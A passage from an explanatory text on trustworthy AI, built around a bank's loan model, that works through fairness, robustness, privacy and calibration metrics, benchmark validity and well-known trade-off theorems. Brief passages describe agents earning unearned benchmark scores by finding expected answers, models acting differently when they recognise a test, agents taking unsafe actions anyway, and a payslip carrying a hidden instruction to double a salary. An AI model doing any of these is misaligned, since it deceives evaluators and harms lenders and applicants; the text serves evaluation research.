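If Ryan is right, the bank could keep its tests and its vendor contract almost exactly as they are, but it would change its language. A refusal letter would say that the bank had made the decision, using a model, and would name someone who could reconsider it. Training would teach loan officers which applicants they can rely on the model for, without encouraging them to trust it. If the bank used an agent, it would also write down what the agent may not do on its behalf, including things a sensible employee would know without being told.

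The political criticism would affect governments and standards bodies more than the bank. They would name forbidden uses in law, limit the share of seats that companies hold on drafting committees, and publish who asked for each deletion. Some of these measures still matter now that the AI Act is in force, because committees are still writing its technical standards. A bank that took the criticism seriously would ignore the word "trustworthy" in a sales brochure unless the vendor attached a promise that an outsider could check.

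Accepting the argument of Laux and colleagues would require more of the bank. It might set up a panel that included people it had refused, tell the panel how many wrongful refusals each possible cut-off would cause and in which groups, and give its members a real say in the choice. The panel would be slow, and its members might disagree as much as the expert group did. They would also need believable figures for wrongful refusals, which the bank can't get from its ordinary records.

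## Can the properties be measured well enough to rely on?

Before a panel could argue about wrongful refusals, somebody at the bank would have to count them, which means deciding what makes a refusal wrongful, whose files to look at and how many are enough. Most properties on the official lists raise the same difficulties, and for some, nobody has agreed on what to count.

### From a word to a number

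Engineers usually measure robustness by disturbing the inputs and counting how many answers stay right. The bank could take 1,000 past loans and make several small changes to each file, such as moving the income up or down by 2%. A file passes only if the model gets it right under every change:

robust accuracy = files the model gets right under every change / all files.

Suppose the model gets 900 of the 1,000 original files right, but 60 of those predictions flip under at least one change. The remaining 840 give it a robust accuracy of 84%. Most of the 60 will be close to the cut-off. The figure depends heavily on which changes the bank tried. A recession lowers thousands of incomes at once and changes how likely a person with a given income is to default, so a model that scores 84% on this test could still do badly in one.

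For fairness, the usual approach is to compare error rates between groups. If a "positive" is a person whom the model flags as a likely defaulter, one common measure is

false positive rate = good borrowers flagged / all good borrowers.

Another is positive predictive value, or precision, the share of flagged borrowers who default.

| | Long credit history | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 160 |
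| Borrowers who repaid but were flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Borrowers who defaulted and were flagged | 60 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 33% |

In this invented example, a good borrower with a thin file is five times as likely to be flagged, and a flag is also weaker evidence of default. The two measures can disagree, so it matters which one a contract names. Both need data on enough people. Among the 160 good borrowers with thin files, the observed false positive rate is 25%, but the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 32%. If the bank has only 12 good borrowers who recently returned from abroad, and the model flagged three of them, the observed rate is also 25%, but the plausible range is about 5% to 57%.

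Privacy has a measure with firmer mathematics, called differential privacy. The idea is to add random noise during training so that no single person's record makes much difference to the finished model. A training method M has privacy level ε (epsilon) if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

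Suppose that if the bank left a certain past borrower's file out of the training data, an outsider studying the finished model would have a 1% chance of concluding that the borrower missed payments. Including the file can raise that chance to at most 1.1% with ε = 0.1, and to at most 2.7% with ε = 1. With ε = 10, the formula permits a 22,000-fold increase, which is no protection in this case. There is no agreed safe value of ε, so a vendor can truthfully advertise differential privacy while promising very little. The guarantee also covers only the people in the training data, so it doesn't stop the model from inferring an illness from the nurse's pharmacy payments when she applies.

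For calibration, the standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The bank sorts its loans into bands by predicted chance of default, finds the gap in each band between the average prediction and the share who really defaulted, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = sum over bands of (loans in band / all loans) × |predicted rate − actual rate|.

| Loans in band | Predicted default | Actual default | Gap |
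|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| 300 | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| 100 | 20% | 32% | 12 points |

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 points, which is low even though the model badly underestimates the risk of the 100 riskiest borrowers. A model that predicted the overall default rate of 8.9% for everybody would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing between applicants. Calibration is also hard to check with small samples. To confirm a vendor's promise that the model is calibrated to within one percentage point, the bank would need about 4,000 loans with scores near 12% just to check that one band, and a credit union may never make that many.

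### Properties without an accepted measure

In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications to look for ways to score a system on each of the seven requirements in the European guidelines. They could list a range of established metrics only for fairness. For the other six requirements, they offered starting points and any metrics they found.

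Accountability is probably the property furthest from having a score. One paper in their review set out conditions that an accountable organisation should meet, but gave no way to score how well it meets them. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the agency's playbook on testing, recommends using "accountability metrics" to find out whether developers keep clear lines of responsibility and are open to inquiries, but it doesn't define any such metrics.

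The bank could easily count, for example, the days it takes to answer a complaint or the share of refusals it reverses on appeal. But a reversal rate of only 1% may mean that the bank made few mistakes or that nobody takes its appeal process seriously, and someone would have to read the files to find out which. Much of the evidence also becomes available only after something has gone wrong. No test of the Horizon software could have shown how the Post Office would treat the postmasters it accused.

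An inspector can still check whether the bank has named someone with the authority to change a decision. That judgement about the organisation may be sound, but it doesn't fit in a table of scores. NIST tells organisations to record which properties they "will not – or cannot" measure and to justify leaving them out. This is useful because people who compare two systems by their scores can easily forget the properties that have none.

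### Scoring language models on several properties

The bank can test its five hundred trees on its own loan records. A language model, such as the one inside an agent that handles applications, is harder to test because people can ask it almost anything. Researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

Two early benchmarks covered several properties together. DecodingTrust (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT models on properties such as toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026). TrustLLM (2024) named eight properties. According to *TrustLDM* (2026), it tested 16 models on six of them, but not on transparency or accountability. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because later models have replaced the ones they tested.

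*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrustGen, which produces new questions instead of reusing a fixed set. One component gathers material, sometimes by browsing the web. A second turns it into test questions, and a third varies their wording and context. Huang and colleagues used TrustGen to test 19 language models, 8 image generators and 10 models that take both images and text.

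The language models' average scores ranged from 74.9 to 82.8 out of 100, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the gap between the most advanced models had narrowed. But in the table behind those averages, 16 of the 19 language models have fairness and privacy scores that are identical to two decimal places. The two columns come from different tests, so one was probably copied into the other by mistake. An error of 20 points in one of the seven columns would move a model's average by almost 3 points. The top six models are only about 1 point apart, so their order is unreliable.

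*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a later, larger and more informative study, ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results under nine headings. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 81.8, and the twentieth-ranked model was only 8.4 points behind. The scores under each heading varied much more. GPT-4o had the highest privacy score, 91.1, but scored only 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards.

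Deniz and colleagues converted the results of these different tests to the same scale so that they could average them. One fairness test measures how strongly a model's predictions of income or occupation are associated with traits such as gender and race, from 0 (no association) to 1. They subtracted that result from 1 so that higher is better, then averaged it with the results of three other tests, one of which checks whether the model favours particular ideologies. GPT-5's fairness score is 68.8. A bank can't tell from that score how many women the model would wrongly refuse a loan, or even whether it would treat women worse than men.

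Benchmarks can also use the same word for very different tests. TrustGen gives GPT-4o a robustness score of 99.0. In aiXamine, the model scores 62.6 on questions altered to mislead it and 86.9 on ordinary text rewritten in unfamiliar styles, including Shakespearean and biblical English. All three figures may be correct, but a vendor could advertise any of them as the model's robustness score.

A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points while the privacy score fell by 21.7. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy fell in five of the seven model families they compared across generations. Adding reasoning can also change a model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports higher toxicity in reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were compared with. A bank that upgrades its agent therefore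 can't assume the old scores still apply.

Agents add a difficulty because their actions matter as well as their answers. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) objects that people often invoke the trustworthiness of agents without defining it in a measurable way. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass/fail test can't distinguish an agent that fails at a malicious task from one that goes along with it. Some of the weaker models they tested repeatedly went along. For a bank, an agent that can't work out how to leak a customer's file is very different from one that refuses to, especially if the bank plans to upgrade to a more capable version.

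### Tests that measure something else

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. If a test lacks construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. One way to check is to see whether models rank similarly on tests of the same property and differently on tests of other properties.

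Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety tests mostly measure a model's general capability. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

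| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ordinary ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question lacks the facts to answer it | BBQ, ambiguous part | −37.3% |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
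| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first three tests therefore add little to what a buyer can learn from an ordinary capability score. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. People often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what happened. Across language models, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A close relative of expected calibration error (ECE) correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%. A vendor's new model may therefore have a better Brier score because it is more accurate, even if its stated confidence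 is no better calibrated.

A test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and a bank choosing a model cares whether it makes false statements, not whether safety research produced the improvement. Ren and colleagues' argument is stronger against companies that claim progress on safety than against buyers who use the scores to compare models. A buyer should worry more about the bottom of the table, where the more capable models did worse.

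In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended the inquiry to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Tests of the same safety property often agreed only weakly about which models were better. Some of the tests may be bad, or their makers may have meant different things by the same word. A more serious problem is that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already warned about the BBQ questions that supply the facts needed to answer them. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

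Another follow-up found that some scores reward a model for showing no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score

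F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Whether the test seemed to measure capability also depended on the scoring formula. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16.

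Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes and ignores whether it refused. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. It may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the opposite gap in several other benchmarks, where agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Tests of whether an agent recognises unsafe actions are therefore a poor substitute for tests of its behaviour.

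All these correlations are somewhat uncertain. When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, scores on the two tests seemed strongly negatively correlated, at −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample, but its weaker correlations could still change a good deal with a different set of models.

### Leaked questions and unearned scores

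A bank that tested its model on the same loans it had trained on would overestimate the model's accuracy. Tests of language models have this problem on a large scale because the models learn from much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. If a model can answer 70% of new questions but has memorized the answers to 30% of a test, it will score 79% (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70), and nobody can tell from the score alone that it is inflated.

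Researchers have tried several remedies for benchmark contamination. TrustGen generates new questions, which are much harder to memorise, but one round of testing can be easier than the next, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. Other researchers keep most of their questions secret, so outsiders have to trust them about the quality of those questions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the public benchmarks but adds contamination checks for those with known risks.

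An agent can also get a good score without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a second stage of checks after the benchmark gives its score. The checker reruns the benchmark's grading program on the saved output and reads the record of the agent's steps to see whether the agent earned the result. It then compares what the agent claimed with what happened, and runs the agent again to see whether the score is repeatable. The bank could run similar checks on a sample of its agent's credit reports.

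Recent models also often classify their situation as a likely test, so their behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Right once and right every time

An average can hide failures that matter a great deal to the person relying on a system. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants that need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of them and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

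They asked 18 models each question six times. If a model was right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of its answers, picked at random, are all right is

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *c*. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

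| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The differences between models were also larger when they had to be right every time. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency, although part of that gap came from refusals, which counted as failures.

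The standard is severe. If the top five models' errors had been scattered at random, they would have got all 16 right only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. This is fairly good news for a bank, which can discover a mistake that an agent makes every time and send those cases to a person. Occasional mistakes are harder to catch. Averaged across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

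These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had answered incorrectly. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent, because people were not asked the same questions repeatedly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and someone with that accuracy, making errors at random, would get four different questions all right only 68% of the time. The exam does show that a single-try score is a poor guide to consistency, which the bank needs if no officer will check the agent's work.

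Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads scanned payslips is a greater concern for the bank than one that reads typed text. Averages over different kinds of attack are also uninformative, because a model that resists one kind may fail easily against another. In *aiXamine*, the average gap between a model's best and worst category within a jailbreak test was 47 points.

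Most safety tests also ignore how bad a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the 210 it examined scored safety only as a rate of passes and failures. Such a score gives the same weight to an agent misspelling the nurse's name as to an agent emailing her bank statements to a stranger.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and other controls that stop a system from producing forbidden content. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. If the announcement is right, no test could certify a language model as completely secure.

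*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes another. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement it can never verify. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

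1. Pick a large number *n*. There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, some of them can't be printed by any program that short.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about some forbidden prompt. Then someone could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
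3. This program has a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes up very little space. (A million needs only 20 binary digits.) For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n*.
4. A short program has now printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact.

The unverifiable truth is therefore about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden, which is what a guardrail has to get right. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A filter that blocks every prompt would be useless, but no forbidden prompt would get past it. A proof that every useful filter can be evaded would need an assumption about which prompts the filter must let through, and Vassilev's proof has none.

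A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a long enough list could name every forbidden one. Vassilev answers that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all. This is true, but it makes exhaustive testing impractical rather than logically impossible. Also, in one branch of the second proof, the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so a good checker ought to reject it.

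NIST concludes from the proof that if a fixed set of guardrails can't be secure for good, testing a system once before launch isn't enough. But the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search difficult. NIST recommends that organisations employ "red teams" to look for new attacks before real attackers find them, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

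This is good advice even if the theorem doesn't establish it. Vassilev also cites research in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time, and people can disguise a request in endless ways. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip for the bank's agent to record twice the real salary. If the bank blocked that wording, an applicant could still use a different one.

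Monitoring works best for failures that leave evidence. If a false payslip gets someone a loan they can't afford, missed payments will reveal the mistake within months. But if the model wrongly refuses a nurse a loan, there will be no payment record to reveal it.

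## Can the properties be achieved together?

A bank might be unable to have every property in one model, even if it could measure each of them exactly. Making a model more private can make it less accurate, and making it fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another. Some trade-offs follow from arithmetic, so no model or loan officer can avoid them. Others have appeared in experiments with particular training methods, and better methods have since made some of those much smaller.

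### Fairness against fairness

The most firmly established result is about fairness alone. Suppose the bank wants the model to have the same false positive rate (FPR), positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR, the share of defaulters the model fails to flag) for applicants with thin files and applicants with long credit histories. As before, a "positive" is an applicant the model flags as a likely defaulter.

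*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) relates these numbers to the base rate *p*, which at the bank is the share of a group who default. The derivation for a group of *N* borrowers takes four steps.

1. Of the *N* borrowers, *pN* default and (1 − *p*)*N* repay.
2. The model flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of the defaulters.
3. Since defaulters make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged good borrowers for each flagged defaulter.
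4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the number of good borrowers flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* borrowers who repay gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but *p* differs, FPR has to differ too. The table shows this for two groups of 2,000 borrowers, with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 30% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
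|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Defaulters flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Borrowers who repay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A good borrower in the riskier group is four times as likely to be flagged, even though flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups and the model misses the same share of defaulters. The bank could instead require an FPR of 10% in both groups. With the FNR still at 30%, the PPV would then be 87.5% in the riskier group and 64% in the other, so officers who treated every flag the same way would be ignoring a real difference in risk. These base rates are much higher than in ordinary lending, but the false positive rates also differ at realistic ones. With base rates of 10% and 5%, a PPV of 40% and an FNR of 50%, they are 8.3% and 3.9%.

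The conflict disappears if the two groups have the same base rate. It also disappears if the model never flags a good borrower, because the false positive rate is then zero for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities, like the nurse's twelve per cent. Their three conditions were that scores are calibrated within each group, that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that borrowers who repay also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

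The reason fits in a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of good borrowers, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*).

Unless *x* is 1, this equation has only one solution for *p*, so two groups with different base rates can't both satisfy it. If *x* is 1, then *y* must be 0, and the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it would still apply if the bank gave the work back to its officers.

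Both results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant about the same for both groups. Both claims were true. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data Chouldechova used, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Under the formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

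The mathematics treats the base rates as fixed, but a bank can sometimes change them. If it charges people with thin credit files more, some of them will default because of the higher payments, so better terms could bring the groups' default rates closer together. With base rates of 10% and 9%, one group's false positive rate would be only about 12% higher than the other's under the formula, a difference many people would accept.

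The theorem matters most when the bank writes its contract. It may be impossible for any vendor to provide both equal error rates and equal predictive value, so the bank has to say which it wants more. An applicant who would repay has most reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of being wrongly flagged. A loan officer who has to act on a flag needs to know the predictive value.

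### Robustness against accuracy

For a while, robustness and accuracy seemed to conflict in a similar way. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented task with one strong clue, which points to the right answer 95% of the time, and many faint clues, which together give the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker can shift every clue slightly, by too little to change the strong clue but enough to reverse all the faint ones.

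Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time when nobody attacks it. The strong clue misleads in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of those, or its total error would exceed 1%. Now suppose an attacker reverses the faint clues in a case where the strong clue is right. The classifier cannot distinguish this case from one where the strong clue misleads, so it gets at least four-fifths of these attacked cases wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

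At the bank, a record of missed payments might be the strong clue. The faint ones might include the time of day when someone applies, which applicants can easily change once they learn that it matters. In a test on handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues made a simple classifier more robust just by leaving out the fainter clues, though it became somewhat less accurate. A bank could likewise leave out the fields that are easiest to fake.

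That theorem applies to an invented task, and the conflict may be milder on real data. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) treats the conflict as something for developers to manage. It splits the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of cases the model gets wrong even without an attack, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but so narrowly that a small change flips the answer. The bank's model got 900 of 1,000 files right and 60 of those predictions flipped, so its natural error is 10% and its boundary error is 6%. The paper's training method, TRADES, targets both parts together by rewarding accuracy and pushing the model's dividing line away from the data.

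In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) then argued that the conflict isn't inherent in ordinary image recognition. They measured how far apart pictures of different classes were in four standard collections. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the closest pair from different classes in each collection was more than twice as far apart as a typical attack moves a picture. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier is therefore possible. It can assign each picture to the class with the nearest example, and no attack of that size would change the answer. Yang and colleagues blamed the conflict on the training methods, which produced models that did much better on their training pictures than on new ones.

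A proof that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to train it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures | Robust models | Average accuracy without attack | Average cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), weaker attacks | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, stronger attacks | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
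| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |

For about half the models, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss of accuracy ranges from 4 to 14 points. Only two robust models in the collection beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. On the evidence up to 2024, the trade-off has been hard to avoid in practice, even though theory says it is avoidable for these pictures.

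Yang and colleagues' argument is less reassuring for lenders, because loan outcomes aren't separated in the way that pictures of cats and lorries are. Two applicants can have identical files, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. Some conflict between accuracy and robustness may therefore be unavoidable in lending.

### Privacy against accuracy for small groups

At each stage of training a neural network, every record pulls the model in some direction. To make the training differentially private, developers usually limit the strength of each pull and then add random noise.

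Differential privacy may reduce a model's accuracy most for the people least represented in its training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500.

| | Accuracy on 2s (common) | Accuracy on 8s (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
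| Private training (ε about 6) | 98% | 77% |

The rare digit, 8, pulled harder because the model had not yet learned it. Early in training its average pull was 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so the limit reduced it most. The limit alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, and most of the loss came when noise was added as well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces in photographs and for African-American English in tweets.

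At the bank, people who have returned from abroad are the minority group, like the 8s. But the effect is less regular in tables, such as loan records, than in pictures. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that, on two sets of tabular data, private training did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group. The effect seems to depend on how complicated a group's data are as well as how many records there are.

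Better methods have since reduced the problem for images. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) started with models already trained on millions or billions of other images and used private training only for the final stage. On ImageNet, the private model reached 88.5% accuracy, 1.4 points below the same model without privacy. On chest X-rays, performance gaps between patients of different age, sex and race were no worse overall than in ordinary models. The headline results use ε = 8, a fairly weak guarantee. Berrada and colleagues calculate that it protects a person unless an attacker can narrow the candidates to fewer than 18. At the much stricter ε = 1, accuracy on ImageNet was still 86.8%.

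It isn't clear how much this helps a lender. The method needs a large amount of data that nobody has to protect, and there is no public collection of millions of loan files. The guarantee also covers only the records used in the final stage, not the people whose pictures went into the earlier one.

A simpler remedy is to choose training settings specifically for private training instead of reusing those of an ordinary model. Earlier work had suggested that this could remove the unequal effect. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on six datasets, four of them tabular. Careful tuning often gave a better balance of performance and fairness but didn't reliably remove the disparity, and every extra round of tuning on private records leaks a little more about them. The results also depended on how the disparity was measured. On income data,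 private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in a common measure of how well the model ranks people.

Results for language models are just as mixed. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that models trained with differential privacy showed less stereotyping when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to different sentences. The improvement did not consistently extend to the text they wrote or the questions they answered.

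Fairness and privacy also conflict in a way that no training method can remove. To check whether its model is fair to people who have worked abroad, the bank has to record who has worked abroad, and the same goes for race or religion. Someone has to hold that information, although an outside auditor could hold it separately from the bank.

### Explanations that leak

An explanation of how a model works can also reveal information about the people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was used for training. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen into arrears, a successful attacker could learn that a neighbour had once been in arrears.

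*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive study of the problem. Its attacks exploit explanations that measure how much the model's answer would change if each fact changed slightly. The size and spread of those numbers depend on how far a record lies from the model's dividing line, and training records tend to lie at different distances from that line than new records do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, notes that more elaborate explanation methods generally leaked less in the 2019 study.

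Refused applicants often want a different sort of explanation, called a counterfactual, such as "we would have approved you if your card debt had been $2,000 lower". This tells them what to change, but it also reveals a point on the model's dividing line between approval and refusal. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that an attacker who combines such points with the model's ordinary answers can attack the model more effectively. A bank might also publish a simplified stand-in for the whole model to be open about its methods, but *SoK* reports that such a stand-in can be even easier to attack than the black-box model it explains.

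These attacks are a reason to choose explanations carefully rather than to withhold them. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested defences that, in the best case, cut the leakage by 95% with little loss of usefulness. The bank can also limit what it explains and to whom. One letter to one applicant reveals very little, but an attacker could learn a lot from a website that explains decisions on thousands of invented applications to anyone who asks.

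### Interpretability against accuracy

NIST says that some organisations might have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that this choice is rarely necessary when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and number of missed payments.

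She argues that on many problems, many different models predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She also points out that people build a model by correcting it repeatedly. A team that can read its model will notice if it treats a missing entry as a sign of wealth, and can then fix the data, while a black box would hide the error. She adds that an explanation produced afterwards can't be completely faithful to the black box, because if it were, it would be the same model and nobody would need the original.

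Her team tested the idea on lending in 2018, in a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants were supposed to build a black box from real credit records and then explain it. Her team instead submitted a model that people could read, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried.

In the 2025 comparison of default models mentioned earlier, however, combinations of many trees beat both logistic regression and the single tree. Rudin could reply that the latter two are among the oldest readable methods, not the best. Her argument also doesn't extend easily to scanned payslips or letters, where no single pixel or word means much. For the bank's five hundred trees, though, she seems right that a vendor that wants to sell an opaque model should have to show, on the bank's own records, how much more accurate it is than the best readable one.

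### Training on human preferences

Chatbots and agents go through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which affects many properties together. It starts from pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Developers train the language model to imitate the preferred answers. This is supervised fine-tuning.
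2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. If it gives two answers the rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). An answer whose reward is one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
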